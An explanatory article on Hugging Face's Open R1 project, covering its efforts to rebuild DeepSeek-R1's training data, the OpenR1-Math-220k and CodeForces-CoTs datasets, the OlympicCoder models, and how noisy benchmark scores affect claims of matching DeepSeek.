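# Open R1's datasets and models: OpenR1-Math, OlympicCoder and Mixture-of-Thoughts

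## What DeepSeek left out and what Open R1 set out to rebuild (January to early February 2025)

Open R1 is a project to rebuild in public the training data and code behind DeepSeek-R1, a language model released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for public download, started the project about a week after R1 came out. R1 is a reasoning model, which means that before its final answer it writes a long step-by-step text, called a reasoning trace, in which it tries out approaches and often corrects earlier steps. OpenAI had introduced a reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining in any detail how it worked. R1 roughly matched o1 on mathematics and programming tests, and DeepSeek let anyone download it.

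The post that announced Open R1 on 28 January 2025 lists three authors, including Lewis Tunstall, a research scientist at Hugging Face. He also spoke for the project in the press. The team released a mathematics dataset in February, a programming dataset and models in March, and a combined dataset with a model trained on it in May.

### Weights and a report, but no data or code

DeepSeek published the weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) of eight models: R1, a forerunner named R1-Zero, and six much smaller models that imitate R1. The accompanying technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), describes how the team made R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model that had only learned to predict text. They used reinforcement learning alone, rewarding correct final answers. R1-Zero solved hard problems, but its traces were difficult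 to read and mixed English with Chinese.

DeepSeek therefore trained R1 in stages. It first trained the base model on a few thousand readable examples and then applied reinforcement learning. Next it had the resulting model write many new examples, kept the correct ones, added material such as writing and translation, and trained the original base model on the full collection. A last round of reinforcement learning also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. DeepSeek also trained the six small models on the same collection.

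DeepSeek kept both the collection and the code private. Meyer wrote in *Fortune* (*Reliable 'reasoning' AI agents may be just around the corner*, 2025) that DeepSeek had outlined its recipe but not released it. In March, Tech Brew's *What DeepSeek has meant for open model developers* (2025) still described the dataset as a mystery. In a talk on 7 May 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 and the Rise of Open Large Reasoning Models*, Tunstall listed four gaps: the training code, how the method scales and at what cost, the verifiers (the programs that check answers), and the data.

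A later, expanded version of DeepSeek's report gives some of the missing details. It lists learning rates, filtering rules and the number of examples (804,745, about half of them mathematics), but doesn't include the examples themselves. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, which covered the peer-reviewed version in September 2025, noted that DeepSeek had not published its training data.

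That absence has left at least one dispute open, because outsiders cannot check directly what R1 was trained on. According to press reports, researchers at OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told the paper's referees that R1 had not learned from copied OpenAI traces. Tunstall, one of the referees, said he could not be completely sure, but that other laboratories' replications suggested DeepSeek's method was good enough not to need them.

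### Tunstall's case for openness

In the May talk, Tunstall placed models on a spectrum from closed models, which users can reach only through a company's servers, to open-weight models, to fully open ones. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model for their own purposes and run it on their own machines or with a provider of their choice. He listed three drawbacks of open-weight models: data contamination, the lack of control for people whose work ends up in the training data, and poor reproducibility. All three arise because outsiders can't inspect the data. He said that publishing the data and training code as well fosters innovation, builds trust and lets anyone build on the result.

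Contamination is a real concern for R1. Guo and colleagues removed training text that shared a ten-word sequence with a test question or its solution, but they concede that this filter misses paraphrases and that tests published before 2024 may have leaked into the training data. The argument from innovation is harder to assess. Tunstall counted more than 1,000 public reasoning datasets by May, but the builders of many early ones needed only R1's weights to generate traces, so the count supports open weights at least as much as open data.

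Open models also raise a safety concern. Meyer pointed out that they tend to be less secure than closed ones and that testers had easily bypassed R1's guardrails. Guo and colleagues themselves warn that further fine-tuning can undo a public model's safety training, yet Tunstall counts the freedom to fine-tune as an advantage of open weights. He answered in Scientific American that without a norm of sharing it becomes "very hard to evaluate whether these systems pose risks or not". This is a good reason to document how a model was made. It does not answer the concern about releasing weights, though DeepSeek had already released R1's.

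### The three-step plan

The analyst Holger Mueller thought the Open R1 team would find it hard to get close to R1 without DeepSeek's datasets, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face wants to reverse-engineer DeepSeek’s R1 reasoning model* (2025). The plan in the project's code repository, Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025), partly avoids this problem by starting with the part of DeepSeek's work that needs the fewest unreleased pieces.

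Step one is to replicate the six small models by distillation, which means training a smaller model (the student) on text written by a stronger one (the teacher). R1's weights are public, so the team could have R1 write new traces to replace the private ones. Step two is to replicate the pure reinforcement learning that produced R1-Zero. This step doesn't use a teacher, and the team expected to need large new sets of problems in mathematics, reasoning and code. Step three is to turn a base model into a finished reasoning model through the full series of stages.

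DeepSeek had worked in roughly the opposite order, training the small models last. Open R1 also could not copy step one exactly. Guo and colleagues sampled their reasoning examples from an intermediate version of R1, taken after the first round of reinforcement learning, and that version is not among the eight models they released. Open R1 had to use the finished model as its teacher.

In early February, Tunstall told Meyer that a first end-to-end demonstration, from datasets to final models, was a few weeks away, but step one alone took until 26 May.

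### How a student learns from a trace

The training method in step one is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It starts with a problem $x$, say a question from a mathematics competition. The teacher writes a response of $T$ tokens (words or pieces of words), $y_1, \dots, y_T$, which contains the reasoning trace and the final answer. The student then processes the problem and the teacher's response, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the student's weights $\theta$ to minimise

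$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Each term is larger when the student gave the teacher's token a lower probability. A probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training therefore changes the student most where its predictions differ from the teacher's text. Over many thousands of traces, the student learns to write like the teacher, including the checking and backtracking.

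The formula does not depend on whether the final answer is right, so a trace that ends in a mistake changes the student's weights just as a correct one does. This is why DeepSeek sampled several responses to each problem and kept only the correct ones.

In reinforcement learning on checkable rewards, the model writes its own attempts instead of copying text. A program scores each final answer against a reference or runs the code against tests, and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. This method needs problems with checkable answers and a model that already solves some of them, whereas SFT needs a good teacher.

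DeepSeek's students range from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters and build on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, two families of open-weight models. According to the expanded report, DeepSeek trained each student on the roughly 800,000 examples two or three times, with up to 32,768 tokens of text at once. The most important student for Open R1 is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which the team later compared its own students with. It started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter base model focused on mathematics.

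### Benchmarks, and a first check of DeepSeek's scores

The team repeatedly used four tests during the project. AIME is a US school mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, and the team mostly used the 2024 problems. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, generally easier than AIME's. GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems released in dated versions. The team later added problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students, for its programming models.

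Scores on these tests are usually pass@1, the chance that a single sampled response is correct. A reasoning model picks its tokens partly at random, so one attempt at a problem is a noisy measure. Guo and colleagues found that removing the randomness, by always taking the likeliest token, produced more repetition and less stable scores. They therefore sample $k$ responses to each problem and compute

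$$\text{pass@1} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is 1 if response $i$ is correct and 0 if not. The benchmark score is the average over all problems. Repeated sampling matters most on AIME, where a single problem is worth 3.3 points in any one run.

Before training its own models, the team checked that it could reproduce DeepSeek's published scores using DeepSeek's published weights. Otherwise, a difference between an Open R1 student and a DeepSeek student might come only from differences in testing. Hugging Face's *Open-R1*, the first progress update (2 February 2025), reports MATH-500 scores for all six DeepSeek students, and the repository has a later set.

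| DeepSeek's student | Hugging Face, first week | Hugging Face, later | DeepSeek's own figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 81.6 | 83.1 | 83.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 91.8 | 94.5 | 92.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 94.2 | 94.1 | 93.9 |
| Qwen 32B | 95.0 | 95.6 | 94.3 |
| Llama 8B | 85.8 | 88.6 | 89.1 |
| Llama 70B | 93.4 | 95.1 | 94.5 |

In the first week, Hugging Face measured the 7B model at 91.8 on MATH-500, against DeepSeek's 92.8, a gap of five problems in 500. The largest gap was for the 8B Llama model, which scored 3.3 points below DeepSeek's figure, but most of that gap disappeared in the later measurement. Hugging Face's two measurements of the 7B model differ by 2.7 points, even though they used the same weights and the same problems. A lead of one or two points on MATH-500 is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

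The match on AIME 2024 is looser. In the repository's tables, the 7B model scores 50.8 against DeepSeek's 55.5, and the 70B Llama model scores 63.0 against 70.0. Hugging Face describes its results as within about one to three standard deviations of DeepSeek's, though three is a loose standard for agreement. It suggests that the number of responses per problem likely explains the differences. DeepSeek's original report didn't specify that number for each test, but the expanded version gives 64 for AIME, the same number Hugging Face used. If DeepSeek tested its small models that way too, the AIME gaps need some other explanation. The results were closer on GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench, where the 7B model came within 1.4 points of DeepSeek's figure on both.

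### Getting traces out of R1

The team also made a start on step two in the first week. It added GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), DeepSeek's reinforcement learning algorithm, to TRL, Hugging Face's library for this kind of training. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same problem, 16 in DeepSeek's runs, and compares each response's reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

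Training makes responses with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. Comparing responses within the group replaces the second large model that older methods train to estimate how well a response will turn out.

The length of R1's responses made both steps difficult. Hugging Face found that responses in OpenThoughts, a dataset of R1 traces from another open project, averaged about 6,000 tokens, or more than ten pages of text, and that some passed 20,000. DeepSeek's private mathematics examples were similar, averaging 6,094 tokens according to the expanded report. Its whole collection averaged 5,355 tokens per example, so DeepSeek's student models had trained on about 4.3 billion tokens. To build anything comparable, the team had to run R1 fast and for a long time.

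R1 fits on 16 of Nvidia's H100 graphics processors (GPUs), so the team started with that many and used the open-source program vLLM to handle requests. This setup could process only eight requests at a time. For each request, the server stores intermediate results for every token so far in a KV cache, and R1's long responses soon filled the memory not taken up by the model's weights. The server then had to interrupt some requests and recompute them later. With 32 GPUs, it could run 32 requests in parallel and hardly ever had to interrupt one. Doubling the GPUs quadrupled the number of parallel requests, which makes sense because the weights take up a fixed amount of memory, leaving most of the added memory for the cache.

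The remaining waste came from the team's own script, which sent problems in batches of 500 and waited for the last response in each batch before sending the next. A few very long traces could therefore leave most of the GPUs nearly idle. The team rewrote the script to keep up to 500 requests open at all times and send a new problem as soon as any response came back. GPU use became much steadier, with no change to the servers.

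## OpenR1-Math-220k and the value of checking answers (February and March 2025)

Once R1 ran steadily on Hugging Face's GPUs, the team could build its first full dataset, OpenR1-Math-220k, which Hugging Face released on 10 February 2025. It contains about 220,000 mathematics problems, each with at least one R1 trace that reached the right answer. The team discarded a large share of R1's traces to build it, and in March it ran an experiment to measure how much this filtering had helped.

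### Writing 800,000 traces

The problems come from NuminaMath 1.5, a collection of school and competition problems with reference answers, which the group Numina had just updated. The team gave R1 400,000 of them, each with an instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in a LaTeX box so that a program could find it. R1 wrote two responses to most problems and four to some, about 800,000 traces in total. Users who discard a wrong response often still have a correct one for the same problem.

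Each response could be up to 16,000 tokens long. R1 could solve only 75% of the problems in under 8,000 tokens, and most of the rest needed the full 16,000. A response that reaches the limit stops before its final answer, so the limit probably excluded some of the hardest problems from the dataset.

The team began with vLLM, which produced about 15 responses an hour for each GPU. It then tried SGLang, another open-source program for serving models, and got 25. On 512 H100s, the faster rate gives

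$$25 \times 512 \times 24 = 307{,}200$$

traces a day, or 800,000 in under three days. The slower rate gives about 184,000 a day, which is presumably why Hugging Face also quotes a figure of 180,000. These hourly rates are averages, since R1 doesn't fit on a single GPU. When a reader asked about this, the team explained that it had measured the output of 32 GPUs and divided by 32.

### Checking the final answers

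Since SFT also trains a model to copy mistakes, the team used Math-Verify to remove traces with wrong answers. This program extracts the final answer from a response, parses it as a mathematical expression and compares it with the reference answer. Comparing the text directly would fail too often. For example, the inequality $1 < x < 2$ and the interval $(1, 2)$ are the same answer, while the ordered triple $(1, 2, 3)$ and the set $\{3, 2, 1\}$ are not. A bare list such as 1, 2, 3 could mean either, so Math-Verify interprets it based on the form of the reference answer. The team fixed several such cases after inspecting the first results.

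Hugging Face found at least one correct response for 55% of the problems. Some of the others failed because their reference answers in NuminaMath were empty or in a form that Math-Verify could not parse. The team therefore used Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to recheck some of the rejected problems, after removing incomplete responses and problems without a reference answer. Llama received the problem, the reference answer and R1's response, with instructions to compare only the final answers and ignore differences in formatting. It wrote a short explanation and a verdict of equivalent, different or ambiguous. This step recovered 28,000 problems.

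One reader pointed out that if 55% of 400,000 is 220,000, recovering another 28,000 problems should bring the total to 248,000. A team member replied that they had run the Llama check only on the dataset's default split, and offered to release the unfiltered data. That explains where the 28,000 came from but not why the total stayed at 220,000. Most likely, the 55% already includes the recovered problems, since the dataset's two parts hold 94,000 and 131,000 problems, which together make 56% of 400,000. If so, Math-Verify alone passed slightly under half of the problems.

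Neither check looks at the reasoning. A trace that stumbles on the right answer through a faulty argument passes both.

### Choosing among correct traces

Models performed best after SFT on the 94,000 problems of the default split. The other 131,000, which Hugging Face calls the extended split, come from additional NuminaMath sources such as cn_k12, a set of Chinese school problems. The team thinks the extended split gave worse results because cn_k12 has simpler questions. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of replication work, describes the 94,000 as the higher-quality part.

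The team's explanation is plausible, but the team also checked the two splits differently, using the Llama judge only on the default split. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *MiroMind-M1*, where they tested within the default split whether longer traces make better training data.

Li and colleagues trained the same model on either the longest traces or an equal number chosen at random. With 30,000 traces, the model scored 35.2 on AIME 2024 when trained on the longest and 29.6 when trained on the random set. With 50,000, the scores were 35.4 and 31.7. The longest traces also led to higher scores on AIME 2025 at both sizes, and on MATH-500 at the smaller size. Li and colleagues suggest that long traces tend to come from complex questions, which would fit the team's view of cn_k12. But the models trained on the longest traces also had more text to learn from.

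When R1 had solved a problem more than once, the Open R1 team used Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, a reward model (a model trained to score responses), to pick the response with the highest score. Student models trained on these responses did no better than those trained on correct responses picked at random. The team had removed the reasoning traces before scoring, so the reward model scored only the closing part of each response. The trace makes up most of what a student copies, so this result gives little evidence about whether ranking the traces themselves would help. The team suggested trying that next.

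### How close OpenR1-Qwen-7B came to DeepSeek's student

To test the dataset, the team trained OpenR1-Qwen-7B on the default split for three epochs (passes through the data). They started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a mathematics model already tuned to follow instructions, whereas DeepSeek had started from the base version. They also adjusted the model's position encoding so that it could handle 32,000 tokens instead of 4,000.

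In its blog post and a short announcement, Hugging Face's *Introducing OpenR1-Math-220k!*, the team claimed that its model matched DeepSeek's 7B student model. The model's download page, *OpenR1-Qwen-7B*, at first listed these February scores, and the team later published a second set there.

| Test | OpenR1, February | DeepSeek, February | OpenR1, revised | DeepSeek, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
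| MATH-500 | 90.6 | 91.6 | 90.6 | 93.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 36.7 | 43.3 | 47.0 | 51.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 33.2 | 35.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | not given | not given | 42.4 | 52.4 |

The February gap of 6.6 points on AIME 2024 is two problems, because DeepSeek's model solved 13 of 30 and OpenR1-Qwen-7B solved 11. All the February AIME scores correspond to whole numbers of problems, which suggests that the team sampled one response per problem. The tie on AIME 2025 is based on just 15 problems, since only the first half of that year's competition was out when the team published. Each model solved six, or 40%.

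A rough calculation shows how noisy such scores are. For a model that solves a share $p$ of $n$ problems, with one response each, the standard error is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{30}} \approx 0.09,$$

or 9 points. For the difference between two such models it is about 13 points. This somewhat overstates the variation between runs, because a model solves some problems nearly every time and others almost never. Even so, a gap of 6.6 points is well within sampling error. Li and colleagues likewise warn that one or two answers can move an AIME score by more than 5 points.

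Scores for DeepSeek's student model on AIME 2024 also varied. DeepSeek reported 55.5, while Hugging Face measured 43.3 in February and later 50.8 and 51.3. These scores for the same weights span 12.2 points, nearly twice the gap that the February comparison was meant to assess.

But a test that noisy can't show that the two models perform equally well. The revised scores are more informative. The page for Hugging Face's *OpenR1-Distill-7B*, which the team released in May, lists the same 51.3 for DeepSeek's student and reports 64 responses per problem. If the team tested OpenR1-Qwen-7B the same way, the standard error of the difference falls to at most 1.6 points, and the 4.3-point gap on AIME 2024 is probably real for those 30 problems. OpenR1-Qwen-7B trails on all four tests and is furthest behind on GPQA Diamond, which is unsurprising for a student trained only on mathematics.

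"Matches" was therefore too strong, though the model came fairly close in mathematics with far fewer examples than DeepSeek's 800,000. Li and colleagues did less well when they independently trained the same starting model on the same split, using different software and a different method of extending the context. Their best run scored 38.1 on AIME 2024, 29.4 on AIME 2025 and 90.4 on MATH-500.

### The March ablation

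In its March update, Hugging Face added information to OpenR1-Math-Raw, the unfiltered version of the dataset. The team had found that many reference answers were incomplete or badly formatted, so it used Llama to extract them again from the reference solutions. For multiple-choice questions, the new answers give both the letter and the content of the correct choice. The team also published the Llama and Math-Verify verdicts on every response so that others could apply their own filters.

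The team then tested the filters in an ablation, an experiment that changes one part of a recipe to measure its effect. The team made six training sets from a random pool of 200,000 samples.

| Filter | Samples kept |
|---|---|
| None | 200,000 |
| Llama or Math-Verify accepts (new reference answers) | 154,000 |
| Llama accepts | 124,000 |
| Math-Verify accepts (new reference answers) | 101,000 |
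| Math-Verify accepts (original reference answers) | 88,700 |
| Both Llama and Math-Verify accept (new reference answers) | 71,200 |

The checking is uncertain. Repairing the reference answers let Math-Verify accept about 12,000 more samples. Even with the repaired answers, Math-Verify and Llama disagreed on about 83,000 of the 200,000 samples. Llama alone accepted about 53,000 of these, and Math-Verify alone accepted the other 30,000. Only 46,000 samples failed both checks, so the unfiltered set may contain many fewer wrong answers than either checker's rejections suggest.

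The team trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen instruct model on each set for one epoch and tested it every 40 steps on MATH-500 and both years of AIME. Early in training, the model trained on unfiltered data scored 0.61 on MATH-500, against 0.72 for the one trained on samples that both checkers accepted. The gap later shrank and the unfiltered set stayed competitive, so the team concluded that more samples helped even when some contained errors. It recommends strict filtering for short training runs and, as a general rule, keeping any sample that either checker accepts.

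The unequal set sizes limit what this result shows. One epoch on 200,000 samples is 2.8 times as much training as one epoch on 71,200. The unfiltered model trained on more wrong answers but also on many more right ones, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. The team chose this design because it wanted to know how much of a fixed pool to keep. To measure the harm done by a wrong trace, it would have needed sets of equal size, such as 71,200 unfiltered samples against the 71,200 that passed both checks.

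The early comparison is fairer, since after 40 steps the models had presumably seen equally many samples. But filtering also changes the mix of problems, which could explain some of the early lead. Training loss was lower on the sets filtered with Math-Verify, and the team assumes that the program favours problems with numeric answers. Bespoke Labs' *Scaling up Open Reasoning with OpenThinker-32B* reports a similarly mild effect of verification in a larger model. Unverified traces could lower scores, but the model trained on them still did well.

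### How later papers filtered and reused the data

Yan and colleagues made a smaller version of the dataset for their training method, LUFFY, by removing traces that failed Math-Verify or were longer than 8,192 tokens. This version has about 46,000 problems, and several groups used it. The length limit reduces the compute needed for training, but it discards the kind of trace that Li and colleagues found most useful.

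Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, used this subset to test a change to SFT itself. In ordinary SFT, a token to which the student gives probability $p_t$ adds $-\log p_t$ to the loss. The gradient of that term is $-\nabla p_t / p_t$, so for a token with a probability of 0.01, $-\nabla p_t$ is multiplied by 100. Wu and colleagues multiply each token's loss by $p_t$, treated as a constant, which cancels the division and leaves $-\nabla p_t$. One explanation they offer is that tokens to which the student gives very low probability are often noise, in which case the method would partly filter the data, token by token.

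Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 15.9 over five mathematics benchmarks. Ordinary SFT on the subset raised the average to 29.2, and the new method raised it to 38.2. SFT on 100,000 examples from the older NuminaMath-CoT had reached only 18.0, but with one epoch instead of three, so R1's traces may not account for all of the difference. On a test of factual questions, however, the new method lowered a model's score from 31.2 to 30.1, while SFT raised it to 36.6.

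*SRFT* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combined the same traces with reinforcement learning. Its 7B model is trained on R1's trace and eight of its own attempts at each problem, with less weight on copying R1 when the model is uncertain. It averaged 59.1 on five mathematics benchmarks, against 54.3 for SFT alone and 49.3 for reinforcement learning alone. The 4.8-point lead over SFT is less secure than it looks, because Fu and colleagues elsewhere report 47.3 for SFT on the same base model and benchmarks, 7 points below the SFT score used in this comparison.

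The largest reuse is in MiroMind-M1. Li and colleagues took every trace from the Open R1 data whose final answer was judged correct by Math-Verify and a language model, which gave them 418,000 traces for 191,000 problems. They added mathematics traces from three other public R1 datasets and removed duplicates and overlaps with the tests, leaving 719,000 traces. Their student, trained from the same base model as DeepSeek's, scored 60.4 on AIME 2024, 45.0 on AIME 2025 and 94.6 on MATH-500, compared with the 55.5, 40.4 and 92.8 they list for DeepSeek's student. Public traces were enough to train a model that equals or passes DeepSeek's 7B student in mathematics. Their comparison with OpenR1-Qwen-7B is less fair, because they list its February score of 36.7 on AIME 2024 beside their own average over 64 responses. Against the revised score of 47.0, their lead falls from 23.7 points to 13.4.

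Li and colleagues also found that a later version of Math-Verify still made mistakes with units, percentages, constants such as $\pi$ and small differences in rounding. They replaced it with a series of checks for their reinforcement learning stage. Rejecting a correct answer does more harm there than in SFT, because it penalises the model for being right instead of just leaving a correct trace out of the data.

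## CodeForces-CoTs and the OlympicCoder programming models (March 2025)

Solutions to programming problems proved harder to check than mathematics answers because good tests are hard to get. On 11 March 2025, a month after OpenR1-Math-220k, Hugging Face released a programming dataset, CodeForces-CoTs, and two models it had trained on that dataset, OlympicCoder-7B and OlympicCoder-32B. It also released a benchmark based on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), whose organisers publish their full tests.

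### Problems without their full tests

CodeForces is a website that runs regular programming contests. The team collected more than 10,000 of its problems, from the first contests up to 2025. About 3,000 of them were missing from CodeContests, an earlier collection by DeepMind. For about 60% of the problems, the team also collected the editorial, in which the organisers explain the correct solution. The team then had R1 solve the problems in C++, the main language of such contests, and in Python, producing nearly 100,000 traces.

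CodeForces judges a submission by running it on many inputs under a time limit. The site displays only about the first 500 characters of each test, so public datasets contain only the tests short enough to fit. Short tests rarely reveal that a program is too slow. A program that compares every pair in a list of 100 numbers makes about 5,000 comparisons and finishes at once. With 200,000 numbers, it makes about 20 billion, far too many for a limit of a few seconds.

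The team picked seven problems where R1's solution had passed every public test and submitted those solutions to CodeForces. All seven failed. If half of all such solutions were correct, seven chosen at random would all fail only 1 time in 128. But seven is too few to estimate the failure rate, and Hugging Face doesn't explain how it chose them.

In *AetherCode*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) criticise the tests in several other programming benchmarks and measure how well automatically generated tests catch incorrect solutions. They collected over 30,000 correct and incorrect human solutions to contest problems. Tests generated by AI agents rejected 89.9% of the incorrect ones. They then recruited 67 competitive programmers to write more tests, until the combined set rejected every incorrect solution in the collection. Open R1 later added generated hard tests for CodeForces problems to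 its repository. If these are about as good as the automatic tests in AetherCode, about one in ten incorrect programs would still pass.

So in March the team had no reliable way to remove wrong solutions from CodeForces-CoTs. This may matter less for SFT than it seems. *OpenCodeReasoning* (Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2025), an Nvidia project, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 151,251 R1 solutions that passed tests and, separately, on an equal number that failed them. The model scored 47.0 on LiveCodeBench with the passing solutions, 52.3 with the failing ones and 54.1 with all 445,618 solutions. Ahmad and colleagues found that the failing solutions came from harder problems, which probably explains their advantage. The passing and failing sets were equal in size, unlike the sets in Open R1's mathematics ablation, but their problems differed in difficulty, so the experiment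 can't isolate the harm done by a wrong solution.

For reinforcement learning, the repository now includes reward functions that run a model's code on IOI and CodeForces problems. Its general code reward is the share of tests a program passes, so a partly correct program still receives some reward.

### The IOI 2024 benchmark

The IOI has six problems, each worth up to 100 points, and the organisers divide each problem into subtasks. The last subtask is usually the full problem, while others restrict the input and can be much easier. A program earns a subtask's points by passing all of its tests within the time limit. Contestants may submit 50 programs per problem and keep their best result on each subtask:

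$$\text{score} = \sum_t \max_{c \in S} s_t(c),$$

where $S$ is the set of programs submitted for the problem and $s_t(c)$ is the number of points that program $c$ earns on subtask $t$.

The team split the 2024 problems into their subtasks and asked each model for 50 programs per subtask. *Seed-Coder* (ByteDance Seed, 2025), which reused the benchmark, counts 41 subtasks, so each model wrote about 2,050 programs, of which the team could submit at most 300. The team submitted one program for the last subtask of a problem, then one for the second to last, and so on in rotation, skipping any subtask that an earlier submission had solved. For each subtask, it submitted the programs with the longest responses first.

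This order of submission comes from *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI had entered its o1-ioi system in the 2024 contest under the same conditions as the human contestants. The system generated 10,000 programs per problem, grouped those that gave the same outputs on generated inputs, and ranked the groups partly with a learned scoring function. It scored 213 points, whereas 50 random submissions per problem would have averaged 156. For its later model o3, OpenAI simply submitted the 50 programs, out of 1,024, on which the model had spent the most computation. Open R1's preference for long responses is closer to the method used for o3.

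Later evidence on that preference is mixed. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, tested it on the 2025 IOI with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. Submitting the programs with the longest traces scored 277 points, compared with 300 for random choice. But when they first grouped programs that behaved alike, choosing the longest response to represent each group scored 447 points, compared with 406 for a random representative. They had 5,000 programs per subtask, so their longest traces were probably more extreme than the longest of Open R1's 50.

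Hugging Face warns that its rule may penalise models that don't write reasoning traces, since a longer response from them doesn't indicate more careful work. The team trained OlympicCoder-32B from one such model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, so the rule may exaggerate how much the training helped. The team therefore also scored all the programs without the submission limit, so that the order of submission didn't matter.

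Hugging Face also released R1's traces on IOI problems from 2020 to 2023, but not on the 2024 problems, which it kept for testing.

### How the OlympicCoder models scored

The team tested more than 40 models, and none reached a bronze medal, which about half of the contestants win, though OpenAI's o1 came very close. *Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025) gives the 2024 thresholds as 217 points for bronze, 289 for silver and 360 for gold. Under the 50-submission limit, OlympicCoder-32B beat o1-mini and its teacher, R1, while OlympicCoder-7B beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Hugging Face said the 32B model beat every open-weight model it tested, including some "over 100x larger", though R1, at 671 billion parameters, is only about 20 times as large.

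Ahmad and colleagues tested both models independently.

| Model | LiveCodeBench | IOI 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| OlympicCoder-7B | 40.9 | 127 |
| DeepSeek's Qwen 7B student | 38.0 | not given |
| OlympicCoder-32B | 57.4 | 153.5 |
| DeepSeek's Qwen 32B student | 58.1 | not given |
| QwQ-32B | 61.3 | 175.5 |
| R1 | 65.6 | not given |

OlympicCoder-32B beat its teacher, R1, on the IOI, but R1 leads it by 8.2 points on LiveCodeBench. The team had trained OlympicCoder only on C++ contest problems, which are much closer to the IOI than to LiveCodeBench, where solutions must be in Python. The IOI submission limit may also have suited one model better than the other, since Hugging Face claims the win over R1 only under that limit. QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model from Alibaba, beat OlympicCoder-32B on both tests. The claimed lead over all open-weight models therefore depends on which models the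 team tested and how.

The OlympicCoder models score about the same on LiveCodeBench as DeepSeek's distilled models of the same size. Ahmad and colleagues at Nvidia ran each model once on 279 problems, which gives a standard error of about 3 points, so the small gap at each size means little. ByteDance Seed also found a small difference at 7B, with 37.9 for OlympicCoder and 36.5 for DeepSeek's model. In the Nvidia test, OlympicCoder-7B did better than DeepSeek's model on hard problems (12.2 against 7.0) and worse on easy ones (82.1 against 86.6). This would be expected after training on contest problems, but the differences come from a single run.

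ByteDance Seed trained its own 8-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning after a short round of distillation. The model also beat R1 on the IOI benchmark, but it scored well below the bronze medal threshold.

### AI systems at the Olympiad since 2025

Open R1's ranking is now a historical record. AI systems have since passed the gold threshold and then the best human score.

| System | Contest | Score | Gold threshold |
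|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | IOI 2024 | 395.64 | about 360 |
| gpt-oss-120b with Samadi and colleagues' method | IOI 2025 | 446.75 | 438.3 |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | IOI 2025 | 439.28 | 438.3 |
| Nvidia's competition system | IOI 2026 | 535.4 | 361.12 |

OpenAI also reported a gold-level result at the 2025 contest, equal to sixth place among the human contestants, but didn't disclose its method. Samadi and colleagues were the first to reach gold with an open-weight model, using a benchmark they had modelled on Open R1's. Much of their score came from generating more programs and choosing well among them. gpt-oss-120b scored 332 with 50 programs per subtask, the number Open R1 used, and 447 with 5,000.

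Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) is closer in size to OlympicCoder-32B, with 30 billion parameters. It passed the gold threshold by about one point, using up to 2,000 generations split into rounds. In each round, the model had access to the judge's verdicts on its earlier submissions. The OlympicCoder models had written all their programs before the team submitted any.

Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) report the 2026 result in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*. They ran a 550-billion-parameter model during the contest, before the problems became public, under the contestants' limits on time, submissions and internet access. The run was unofficial, and the IOI did not supervise it. The top contestant, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27, as People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026) also reports.

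Ficek and colleagues still relied heavily on distillation. SFT on traces from a newer DeepSeek model raised their smaller model's single-attempt score on the 2025 problems from 130 to 280, and reinforcement learning raised it to 291. They suspect that their all-or-nothing reward limited the gain from reinforcement learning. When every attempt in a GRPO group gets the same reward, every advantage $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Open R1's partial credit makes such ties less likely.

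By 29 October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% across three years of problems on Vals AI's *IOI* leaderboard (2026). The models work there as coding agents and can write and run their own tests, but they get no score until they finish. Gemini 4 Argon's perfect score includes the 2026 problems, which appeared after it was trained.

### What the team learned about training

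The team drew five lessons from its SFT experiments, in which it used LiveCodeBench to compare recipes and ran only the best models on the IOI benchmark. The training solutions were all in C++ but LiveCodeBench requires Python, so Hugging Face's *Model Card for OlympicCoder-32B* calls the test "partially out-of-domain". A recipe could therefore score badly because it weakened the model's Python, even if it improved its reasoning.

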